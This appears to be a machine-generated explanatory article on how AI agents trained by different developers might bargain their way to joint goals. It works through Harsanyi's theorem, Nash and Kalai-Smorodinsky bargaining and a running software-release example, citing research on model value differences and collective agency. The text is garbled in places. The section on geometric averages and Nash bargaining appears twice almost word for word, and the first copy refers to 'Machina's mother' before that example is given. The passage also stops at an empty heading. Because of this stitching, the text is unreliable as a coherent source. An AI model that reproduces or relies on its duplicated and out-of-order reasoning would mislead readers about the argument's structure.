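# Negotiated compromise goals among differently trained AI agents

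## What would it mean for a group of AI agents to have a goal that none of its members has?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal without a person approving each step. It might fix bugs, book freight or negotiate a price. Different companies build agents, train them differently, and deploy them on the same task or in the same market. When two agents favour different results and neither can act alone, they may settle on something in between. A negotiated compromise goal is a goal that a group of agents reaches by bargaining and that no member would pursue alone.

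Economists have studied bargaining between people and firms for decades, and philosophers have long disputed whether a company or a committee can have aims of its own. Both subjects are now relevant to AI, because agents might together arrive at an aim that no developer intended. The phrase "a goal that none of its members has" can describe something common in any office, or something that sounds alarming and needs a different cause.

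### A running example

Suppose one developer trained agent A to favour speed and another trained agent B to favour reliability. The agents jointly manage a piece of software and have to choose how to release the next version. A fast release goes to every user tonight, a slow release waits for full testing, and a staged release goes to a few users now and to the rest as bugs turn up. If A and B cannot agree, no version is released.

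| Option | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast release | 10 | 0 |
| Slow release | 0 | 10 |
| Staged release | 7 | 7 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each column of numbers is a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. According to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an agent's preferences must be complete and transitive for such numbers to exist. Complete means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. These conditions only put the outcomes in order. The sizes of the numbers become meaningful if we also assume that a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The 7 in A's column then means that A is indifferent between a certain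 staged release and a lottery with a 70% chance of the fast release and a 30% chance of the slow one. Both agents also prefer the staged release to a coin toss between the other two, which is worth only 5 to each.

A's 10 need not be the same size as B's 10, because each scale measures one agent's preferences. Anyone who wants to add the columns must first decide how many of A's points equal one of B's.

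The bottom row of the table shows the outside option, which is what an agent would get without an agreement. A would get only 7 from the staged release and 10 from having the project to itself, but it can't have the project to itself. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* makes a similar point about agents that divide the work of a joint plan. There, the utility of a deal is the worth of the agent's goal minus the cost of its part in the plan. An agent that would be better off alone can still gain from the deal, so it may be rational to compromise.

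An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better for one agent without being worse for another. All three releases are Pareto-optimal. Moving from the fast release to the staged one, for example, would leave A three points worse off. Pareto-optimality rules out the coin toss and releasing nothing, but it doesn't determine which of the three releases to choose. A and B settle on the staged release, which neither ranks first.

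### How training can give agents different aims

Most current AI agents run on large language models. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, often with a written specification of how it should act. No specification covers every conflict between two values, and models from different developers can act differently in the cases their guidance doesn't cover.

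In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for those clashes by generating over 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two values. One request is for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The twelve models they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Anthropic's Claude models tended to express ethical responsibility more often, and OpenAI's models efficiency, which roughly matches B and A respectively. These counts are limited because a Claude model did the labelling and the team counted values only in scenarios it had picked for high disagreement. On some values, such as business effectiveness, the models did not divide by developer. The team also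 did not isolate a cause, but names pretraining data, later training data and the specifications as candidates. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) adds weaker support. Models from China-based providers differed from the rest on selected moral and personality dimensions, but the groups were small and mixed, and the paper treats the association as exploratory.

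The step from "these models differ" to "training can set an aim" has firmer evidence in a narrower setting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and a stated spread of returns (its standard deviation). They fitted a utility function of the form

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

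where μ is the average return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, but β ranged from about 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B). Some arithmetic shows what that gap amounts to. Offer both models a safe portfolio returning 5% with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one returning 12% with a standard deviation of 30. On the fitted values Qwen scores the risky portfolio higher (8.8 against 4.6), and Ministral the safe one (3.6 against 0.1). If the two had to hold a single portfolio between them, they would have something to bargain about.

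Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned one model (continued its training on chosen examples) towards two different values of β, and its choices matched the targets closely. So a developer can train a model to follow a chosen utility function, at least for this kind of choice. The functions that models start with are less consistent. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, which a stable utility function should not allow.

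A more serious worry about inferring goals from choices is that a model can rank outcomes coherently and still not work harder for the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models, and these predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if its essay or translation won a competition. Judges who could not see the offers preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, with the same outcome on offer both times, judges preferred the work a model produced when urged to try hard over its ordinary work 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better. A and B are idealised in this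 respect, because their numbers are supposed to determine what they do, including how hard they bargain.

Different instructions can also set two agents at odds. For example, a company could tell one copy of a model to act for a buyer and another copy to act for a seller. Here, differently trained agents are those whose aims or dispositions differ because of their training, and still differ when their instructions are the same.

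### Three senses of "no member holds it"

In the weakest sense, a group has a goal that none of its members has when it settles on an option that is nobody's favourite, as A and B do with the staged release. This requires no special mechanism. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which two agents choose a point x between 0 and 1. One has the utility function |2x − 1|, which is highest at the two ends, and the other has 1 − |2x − 1|, which is highest in the middle. The compromises are ¼ and ¾, where each agent gets ½, and neither agent would have picked either point for itself. The two utilities add up to 1 at every x, so the compromise only divides a fixed total. A and B gain more from compromising, because each values the staged release more than an even chance of getting its own way.

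In a stronger sense, a group has a goal that none of its members has when its ranking of the options differs from each member's. Suppose A and B agree that their points count equally and judge releases by the average of their two scores. A ranks fast above staged above slow, and B ranks them the other way round. The average gives the staged release 7 and the other two 5 each, which matches neither agent's ranking. Both can still accept this ranking because each does better under it than with no release. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on bargaining between agents that cannot communicate, uses the term "compromise utility function" for a weighted sum of the members' utilities, such as this average.

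The more alarming sense is a goal that every member rejects. Suppose the table also included a release that leaks users' data and is worth −5 to both A and B. Either agent could refuse it and take its outside option of 0, so two agents that understand the terms would never agree to it. Bargaining can produce an outcome that is nobody's favourite, or a joint utility function that differs from every member's own, but a group can only reach a goal that all its members reject through a mechanism that does not require each member's consent.

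An aim that members reject is easily confused with one that is merely absent from their own goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the hypothetical example of moderation bots on a social network, each programmed to raise engagement or to filter out unwanted content. Together they might steadily shift users' political views. The bots' objectives don't mention politics, so no bot opposes the shift, and none negotiated for it.

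### When a group has a goal at all

In this literature, a group is usually said to have a goal if treating the group as a single agent with that goal predicts what it does. This is a practical reply to the objection that only the individual agents have goals and that talk of what "the pair" wants is a figure of speech. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formalises the idea, counting a group as a collective agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* takes the same view and illustrates it with termites. Nobody would explain one termite's movements by a plan to build a mound, but assuming that the colony is building one predicts much of what the colony does.

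The test has to involve predictions that could turn out wrong. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, so such a function rules out no behaviour. A single observed choice is nearly as uninformative, because someone who sees A and B pick the staged release cannot tell whether they share a goal or have only made one deal.

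A new option would show whether A and B have a shared goal or only a deal about one release. Suppose they discover an overnight release with a quick way to undo it, worth 12 to A and 3 to B. If they had only made a deal, B would lose four points by switching and would refuse unless A offered something in return. If they had adopted the average of their scores as a standing rule, they would switch without compensating B, because the new option averages 7.5 and the agreed release averages 7. Treating the pair as one agent with one aim helps only in the second case. A compromise goal in the full sense requires more than agreement on one choice, because it is a rule that carries over to choices the agents had not foreseen.

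Some philosophers require more than predictive success. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses their account to suggest that fully automated corporations might have motivational states distinct from those of the AI agents inside them. The predictive test doesn't depend on what happens inside a group, so it is easier to apply to systems whose workings nobody fully understands, but a positive result is also less significant.

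There is little evidence that present AI agents pass even the weaker test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) reported no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Newer work has found partial evidence of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines emergent collective agency as new capabilities or goals that no single agent possesses. It cites an experiment by Riedl in which agents prompted to think about what others might do organised themselves into goal-directed units, with stable roles that nobody had assigned. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a philosophical essay, interprets records from a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as showing that agents began to cite the value of information to a larger group, beyond the value of their own run, as a reason to continue. Neither is a case of bargaining, since agents can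 take on roles or adopt a group's reasons without giving anything up in exchange.

### Trades, shared goals and designed blends

Several other arrangements can leave A and B with the same staged release. The closest to a compromise goal is a trade, in which each side keeps its own goal but makes a concession in exchange for one from the other. A might accept the slow release this month in return for the fast one next month. A still ranks the fast release first, and will abandon the trade if it gets a better offer and nothing binds it to the agreement.

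Wei Dai (2008) compared trading with merging in *trade or merge?*, a short post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Two companies that want to cooperate can do either. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things that the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep its managers and staff in line with its owners. Dai suggested that AI systems could avoid this last problem by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and handing everything over to it, since they would have to check the new system only once, while building it. Alternatively, each could modify itself to maximise the common function. Every member would then have the joint goal, so "a goal that none of its members has" would describe it only before the deal. Dai's post is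 an argument about hypothetical agents and reports no experiment, but it shows clearly that a merger differs from a trade in replacing the agents' original goals.

Agents can also agree because their training made them alike. Two copies of A would choose the fast release without negotiating, and the pair's goal would be A's. *From AGI to ASI* treats copies of one base agent as the extreme case of a coordinated collective. Separately trained agents may also come to have similar goals. Mazeika and colleagues report utility convergence, a tendency for the utilities of more capable models to resemble one another. To the extent that this holds, agents from several developers that pursue the same aim may have shared it from the start.

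However, agents whose goals fit the same description can still want different things. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of traders in a financial market who all have the goal of maximising their own profit. Each wants a different trader to profit, so they have as much to bargain over as A and B do.

The last look-alike is a blend that a designer chose. A developer could train a single model, C, to value speed and reliability equally, and C would score the three releases 5, 5 and 7 and pick the staged one. The developer could also build the blend out of parts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* describes a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, which have different jobs but exist only to serve the collective goal of producing code. The parts of such a system need not share its goal. In actor-critic learning, a standard way to train AI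 systems by reward, the actor chooses whatever the critic scores highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. The combination maximises the reward, as its designers intended, though neither part does so alone. Model C would make the same choices as a pair of agents that had bargained their way to an equal average. But C's developer picked the weights on speed and reliability and can change them, whereas A and B arrived at theirs through what each could offer and refuse.

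Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a family of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, which is the same as maximising the average logarithm. One of them is Nash bargaining, a standard method for dividing the gains from an agreement. For A and B, the geometric average is

G = U_A^w × U_B^(1 − w)

where each utility is the expected worth of the lottery to that agent, measured from what it would get without an agreement.

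The geometric average and the sum give quite different results when one agent has much more weight. With a weight of 0.8 for A, the sum is highest for the fast release (8, against 7 for the staged one), but the geometric average for that release is zero because B gets nothing. The geometric average is highest for a lottery with a one-third chance of the fast release and a two-thirds chance of the staged one, which is worth 8 to A and about 4.7 to B. As A's weight rises from 0.7 to 1, the chance of the fast release rises smoothly from zero to one. At 0.7, where the two releases tie on the sum, the geometric average is highest for the staged release alone.

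A group that ranks options this way does not maximise expected utility. The lottery scores about 7.2, the staged release 7 and the fast release 0, so the group strictly prefers the lottery to either of its prizes, as Machina's mother does. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* attributes this to the multiplication, which can make a mixed strategy better for the agents acting together than any single action. It also clarifies that when Garrabrant says Nash bargaining lets agents agree on a "policy" instead of an action, "policy" means a probability distribution over actions.

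## What form of joint goal does bargaining theory predict?

When A and B ranked the releases by the average of their scores, they used a weighted sum that gave each agent a weight of one half. The best-known argument for giving a group's joint goal this form, though perhaps with unequal weights, is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Critics accept the mathematics but dispute whether groups meet the theorem's premises. The premise about the group itself is the hardest to defend.

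### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about ethics. His "social" preferences were one person's judgements about what is good for society, and he asked how they should depend on the preferences of its members. The same reasoning applies to a group of AI agents if four premises hold:

- Each member maximises expected utility. Besides being complete and transitive, its preferences must meet two conditions on lotteries. Continuity means that if it ranks P above Q and Q above R, some lottery between P and R is exactly as good as Q. Independence means that if it is indifferent between two options, it stays indifferent when someone mixes each of them with the same third option at the same odds.
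- The group also maximises expected utility. It has its own ranking of all the lotteries, and this ranking meets the same conditions.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the conclusion as a formula that holds for every lottery p:

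W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here W is the group's utility function, the U's are the members' utility functions, the a's are positive weights, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. For two agents, we can rescale the weights so that A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w.

Unanimity is easy to defend for agents that bargain, because two agents that would both gain from a switch have no reason to refuse it. Shared probabilities are less safe to assume, and Mongin and Pivato show that the premises contradict one another when two members differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. Harsanyi acknowledged that people sometimes break the rules of expected utility, for instance out of a "love of danger", and suggested using the preferences they would have under ideal conditions instead. That may work for moral philosophy, but it is less help in predicting what agents will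 do. The language models whose portfolio choices shifted when a plainly worse option appeared were not following a stable utility function either.

### Why the sum appears

A graph can show each outcome as a point, with its worth to A on the horizontal axis and its worth to B on the vertical axis. The fast release is at (10, 0), the slow release at (0, 10), the staged release at (7, 7), and no agreement at (0, 0). If the agents can also choose by lottery, they can reach any point on the straight line between two of these outcomes. For example, a one-third chance of the fast release and a two-thirds chance of the staged one is worth 8 to A and about 4.7 to B. All the possible lotteries together fill a four-sided shape that is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The Pareto-optimal points lie along the two outer edges, from slow to staged and from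 staged to fast.

For a given weight w for A, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum moves the line outwards. The last points the line touches before it leaves the shape have the highest sum. Changing w tilts the line. Because a convex shape has no dents, every Pareto-optimal point is among the last ones touched at some tilt, and so maximises some weighted sum.

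The argument works only if the agents can use lotteries. Suppose they can't, and the staged release is worth only 4 to each agent. It would still be Pareto-optimal, but no choice of weights would give it the highest weighted sum, because either the fast or the slow release always has a weighted sum of at least 5. With lotteries, the agents could toss a coin between fast and slow, which is worth 5 to each of them, so the staged release would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

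The argument so far covers a single choice, but Harsanyi's theorem is about the group's whole ranking. If A and B each value two lotteries equally, both are indifferent between them, and by unanimity so is the group. The group's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the lottery's utility to A and its utility to B. Since the group and its members all maximise expected utility, each one's utility for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the possible results. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because no other function of the two preserves these averages. Respect for unanimous indifference alone would allow negative weights, and Harsanyi noted that excluding them takes a further postulate. Here the unanimity premise excludes them because it also requires the group to respect unanimous preferences.

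### One outcome, many weights

In the running example, if A's weight is w, the weighted sum is 10w for the fast release, 10(1 − w) for the slow one and 7 for the staged one. The staged release has the highest sum whenever w is between 0.3 and 0.7. In the picture, it is a corner of the shape, so a line can tilt quite far and still rest on it. An observer who sees A and B choose the staged release therefore learns little about their weights.

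The group's full ranking is more informative. With a weight of 0.6 for A, the group is indifferent between the slow release and a two-thirds chance of the fast one (with no release otherwise), since both have a weighted sum of 4. A different weight would change the probability at which the group is indifferent. As Mongin and Pivato point out, the weights can't be inferred this way if the members have the same utility function. For two copies of A, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same ranking as weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

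At a weight of exactly 0.7, the fast release, the staged release and every lottery between them score 7 on the joint goal. The weighted sum doesn't rank these options, but B gets between 0 and 7 points depending on which one the agents pick, so A and B need a further rule to choose. Near the tie, a small change in weight also has a large effect on B, which gets 7 points at 0.69 and none at 0.71.

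The sum also need not measure total benefit. A's 7 for the staged release reflects which gambles A would accept, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers need not measure how strongly someone wants a thing or how much good it does them. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem by cubing a utility function. The order of all the lotteries stays the same, but a lottery's cubed number is no longer generally the probability-weighted average of the cubed numbers for its outcomes. This is a serious problem for Harsanyi's claim to have supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. It is less serious for a prediction about AI agents, because the formula can describe what a group will choose even if nobody's welfare is at stake.

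### The fairness objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the group itself maximises expected utility. Mongin and Pivato use an example from him, which is adapted here to A and B. Suppose the staged release is unavailable and the agents have equal weights. They can choose the fast release outright, or toss a coin between fast and slow. Their average score is 5 either way, so a group that maximises the average is indifferent. But only the coin toss gives B a fair chance of getting the release it prefers. Diamond concluded that the group should prefer the toss, and so should not maximise expected utility.

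Adjusting the weights cannot fix this. An expected-utility maximiser values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, so it never strictly prefers the lottery to every prize in it. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one present and two children who would rather draw lots than hand it to either child. Plenty of people would do the same, and no expected-utility function over who gets the present fits that preference.

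Harsanyi replied first that someone judging for society should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that the argument was about what those standards are. Harsanyi's second reply was that the example omits an earlier lottery. Before anyone knows whether they will be A or B, he argued, a "great lottery of life" already gives each of them a chance of the better position, so a second lottery adds no fairness. Grant and colleagues later answered that an observer may reasonably treat lotteries over who they will be differently from lotteries over what will happen.

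The appeal to the lottery of life seems weak for AI agents that bargain. A and B know which of them wants speed and which wants reliability, and the fact that B might have been trained as A gives it no reason to give up its share. A better reply to Diamond is that a preference for tossing coins is hard to act on. If the coin comes up for the fast release, the group faces the same choice as before, between the fast release for certain and a fresh toss, and its own preference implies that it should toss again. To stop, it has to count the first toss as B's chance. The mother can do this easily enough, but two agents would need to agree on it in advance and keep to it.

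### Multiplying instead of adding

If a group may have a taste for fair lotteries, its joint goal can take other forms. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the mathematics of agents, favours multiplying utilities instead of adding them. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a family of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, which is the same as maximising the average logarithm. One of them is Nash bargaining, a standard method for dividing the gains from an agreement. For A and B, the geometric average is

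G = U_A^w × U_B^(1 − w)

where each utility is the expected worth of the lottery to that agent, measured from what it would get without an agreement.

The sum and the geometric average give quite different results when one agent has much more weight. With a weight of 0.8 for A, the sum is highest for the fast release (8, against 7 for the staged one), which gives B nothing. The geometric average is zero for the fast release because B's payoff is zero. It is highest for a lottery that picks the fast release one-third of the time and the staged one two-thirds of the time. This lottery is worth 8 to A and about 4.7 to B. As A's weight rises from 0.7 to 1, the probability of the fast release rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The tie at 0.7 also disappears, because the geometric average there is highest for the staged release alone.

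A group that ranks options this way is not an expected-utility maximiser. The lottery scores about 7.2, the staged release 7 and the fast release 0, so the group strictly prefers the lottery to both its prizes, as Machina's mother does. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* attributes this preference to the multiplication, which can make a mixed strategy better for the agents acting together than any single action. It also clarifies Garrabrant's remark that Nash bargaining lets agents agree on a "policy", meaning a probability distribution over actions, instead of an action.

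Multiplication has support in older economics as well. As Mongin and Pivato report, Epstein and Segal replaced expected utility for the group with other axioms, including a strict preference for randomising between options that the group finds equally good but its members disagree about. For two members they derived the form

αU_A + βU_B + γU_A² + δU_B² + εU_AU_B

for suitable constants. If γ, δ and ε were all zero, this would be Harsanyi's sum, but the preference for randomising rules that out, because a group that maximises a sum is indifferent between two such options and any lottery over them. If only ε is left, the form is the product of the two utilities, which ranks options exactly as the geometric average does with equal weights.

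Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, questions whether the members' goals would merge into one. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) starts from his earlier argument that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will become more systematic until they converge on a single simple aim. He then considers that AIs might prevent this themselves, since an agent usually has reason to protect its existing goals. In 2025 he sketched a theory that treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents and would describe agents of every size in the same terms. Such coalitions may be unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random and let it maximise its own utility. For A and B, however, a random leader amounts to the coin toss between fast and slow, which is worth 5 to each, and they can get 7 each by staying a coalition. Ngo presented his ideas as half-formed, and unlike Harsanyi's premises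 they do not yet yield a definite joint goal for A and B.

### Why a committee might become a single maximiser

Harsanyi could assume a single consistent ranking because his observer was one person, but two agents that can each refuse a proposal do not start with one. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), once argued that they need never acquire one. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he described a committee that chooses pizza and changes its order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. An indifferent committee would be willing to swap back and forth, but this one refuses to swap in either direction, so its preferences are incomplete.

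A common argument for treating capable systems as utility maximisers is that others could exploit anything else, for instance by selling it a series of swaps that leaves it where it began but with less money. Wentworth pointed out that such schemes don't work on this committee because its preferences never go in a circle. He also argued that a committee with vetoes can represent any circle-free preferences over finitely many options. His main real example is financial markets. What a market will accept depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, so the market as a whole need not have a utility function.

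Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that such a committee still wastes opportunities. Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, considers two trades. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, so Alice would veto it. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms, so Bob would veto it. If they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up one pepper better off. Soares expects agents that value resources to find arrangements like this. He adds that the agents' utility functions alone won't determine the arrangement, because the agents also need some idea of what each considers fair.

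Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, turned this into a general argument, with themselves as the committee. These are three of the pizzas in their example:

| Pizza | Worth to David | Worth to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes block the route through anchovy. They can do better if, before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose they expect 30 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 60 to go from anchovy to pepperoni. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one half, then on average 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni (ignoring knock-on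 effects). The amount of anchovy stays the same, so in effect 30 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which each man values one point more. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to keep filling them until it is a utility maximiser.

The same incentive applies to A and B. Suppose they have agreed on staged releases, which give them 7 each, and expect to discover equal numbers of two new kinds of release, one worth 12 to A and 3 to B and the other worth 3 to A and 12 to B. If both have vetoes, each blocks the kind worth only 3 to it, so they keep getting 7 each. If both give up their vetoes, they average 7.5 each.

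Wentworth and Lorell do not claim a rigorous proof. They note that their committee members are oddly short-sighted, because they plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they vote on trades. A committee that always looked ahead could avoid the waste another way. If it knows that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, it can plan to accept both, and still have no settled preference between mushroom and anchovy on other evenings. Avoiding waste therefore doesn't require complete preferences. Separate agents would have to promise to carry out the plan, because David would rather keep the anchovy once it arrives, but a promise about one pair of trades commits them to much less than a joint utility function would.

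The argument also leaves open what kind of maximiser the committee would become. Wentworth and Lorell build their utility function by putting the options in order and numbering them. That gives the group a complete ranking, but Harsanyi's premise also requires independence. For example, a group that ranks options by multiplying its members' utilities has a complete ranking that doesn't satisfy independence.

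Bargaining over many decisions at once gives a stronger reason to expect a weighted sum. Suppose A and B face two decisions. In the first, A's favourite option is worth 10 points to A and nothing to B, while B's favourite is worth 1 to B and nothing to A. In the second, the stakes are reversed. If they maximise the product of their utilities separately for each decision, they toss a coin each time and expect 5.5 points each in total. If they bargain once over both decisions, each gets its favourite option where it has more to gain, and both get 10. This policy maximises both the product of their total utilities and the equally weighted sum.

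If the agents assign the same probabilities, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, whatever formula they used to find it. Even the lottery that the geometric average selects at a weight of 0.8 ties for the highest weighted sum at a weight of 0.7. Agents that agree on their whole policy in advance and keep to it will therefore act as if they had fixed weights and a rule for breaking ties, but agents that bargain over each decision separately may not.

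## What decides how much weight each agent gets?

Harsanyi's theorem determines the form of the joint goal but not the weights. A and B could satisfy all of its premises with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but then they would choose the fast release and B would get nothing. B would also get nothing without an agreement, so it has no reason to accept those weights.

Bargaining theory first predicts which outcome two agents will agree on, given what each could get without the other. The weights are then whatever numbers give that outcome the highest weighted sum of the two agents' utilities.

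### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash asked what two people should expect from an opportunity to cooperate when neither can affect the other without consent. The answer in Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, is the outcome that maximises

(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B)

where d_A and d_B are the outside options, which together make up the disagreement point. Each bracket is what an agent gains from the deal. Nash did not assume this formula. He derived it from four conditions, or axioms:

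- Pareto-optimality: the agents don't settle on an outcome if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the agents were not going to choose doesn't change the agreement either.

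With outside options of 0 and 0, the staged release has a product of 49, and no other release or lottery beats it. Now suppose A could get 5 alone, perhaps by shipping a cut-down version, while B would still get 0. On the line between the staged and fast releases, B gets 7/3 × (10 − U_A), so the product is

(U_A − 5) × 7/3 × (10 − U_A)

This is highest when A gets 7.5, halfway between 5 and 10. A lottery with a one-sixth chance of the fast release and a five-sixths chance of the staged one gives A that payoff and gives B about 5.83. A never uses its outside option, but having it raises A's payoff by half a point and lowers B's by more than a point.

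These numbers also show why the axioms lead to a product. If we measure each agent's gain in units of its gain at the solution, A's 2.5 and B's 5.83 both become 1, and by scale invariance the agents' choice stays the same. In the new units, the staged release is at (0.8, 1.2), the fast release is at (2, 0), and no available pair of gains adds up to more than 2. A larger, symmetric menu could contain all the real options and still have no pair adding up to more than 2. By symmetry and Pareto-optimality, the agents would choose (1, 1) from that menu. The real menu is the larger one with some options removed, and (1, 1) is still there, so by independence they choose it from the real menu too.

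### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The independence axiom can leave an agent worse off after the options available to it improve. Suppose the outside options are again 0 and 0, and the agents discover a new release worth 10 to A and 6 to B. For any given payoff to A, the most B can get is now at least as high as before. When A gets 7, for example, it rises from 7 to 7.2. But the product of the agents' gains from the new release is 60, so the Nash solution switches to it and B drops from 7 to 6. Kalai and Kalai (2011) recount that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticised the Nash solution for lacking monotonicity, a property that rules out cases like this.

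Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence axiom with monotonicity and kept the others. Monotonicity requires that if the most one agent can get rises at every level of the other's utility, the first agent must not end up with less. Only one solution meets all four axioms. It gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain that agent could make, and it makes that fraction as large as possible. With the new release available, A and B would each get about 7.14.

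When A can get 5 alone, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A's largest possible gain is 5, from the fast release.
2. B can get at most 7.86 while A still gets 5, from a lottery between the slow and staged releases.
3. If f is the common fraction, A gets 5 + 5f and B gets 7.86f.
4. Every point between the staged and fast releases satisfies 7U_A + 3U_B = 70. Substituting gives f ≈ 0.598, so A gets about 7.99 and B about 4.70.

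Monotonicity also has a drawback. Suppose the outside options are 0 again and someone rules out the slow release, which the agents were not going to choose anyway. B's largest possible gain falls from 10 to 7, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives A 7.69 and B 5.38. The Nash solution still gives them 7 each. Agents that expect to bargain by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore have a reason to get each other's favourite options ruled out before talks begin.

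### From outside options to weights

| A's outside option | Solution | Worth to A | Worth to B | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 7 | 7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 5 | Nash | 7.5 | 5.83 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.99 | 4.70 | 0.7 |

Both of the lower agreements are lotteries between the staged and fast releases. These releases have equal weighted sums only when A's weight is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, so the two solutions imply the same weights, even though B does more than a point better under Nash's. At those weights, every lottery between the two releases has the same weighted sum, so A and B also need the bargaining solution to choose one.

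In the Nash solution, each agent's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, which gives a quick way to calculate the weights. A gains 2.5 and B gains 5.83, so their weights are in the ratio 1/2.5 to 1/5.83, or 70 to 30. An agent that needs the deal less gets more weight in it, and the merit of what it wants doesn't affect that weight. With an outside option of 5, A would have had the same weight of 0.7 even if it had wanted something useless.

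Not every outside option secures extra weight. Because the staged release is a corner of the set of outcomes, the Nash agreement doesn't move until A can get more than 4 alone. The Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement moves with any improvement. (Some proposals for merging AI systems tie the weights to each side's chance of winning a war, which is also an outside option, and any outside option can change after the deal.)

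Training can also affect an agent's share through its bargaining skill and attitude to risk. Economists represent differences in bargaining skill by dropping the symmetry assumption and raising each agent's gain to a power. If two agents divide a fixed total and the powers are 0.6 and 0.4, they get 60% and 40% of it. To see the effect of risk aversion, suppose two agents are splitting $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One values money in proportion to the amount, and the other, which is risk-averse, values it by its square root. The product of their gains, √x × (100 − x), is highest when the risk-averse agent's share, x, is about $33. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, the most risk-averse model was almost four times as risk-averse as the least. A developer that trains for caution may be reducing its agent's share without knowing it, although the effect can reverse when the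 agreement is itself a gamble.

### Why the scales can't be compared directly

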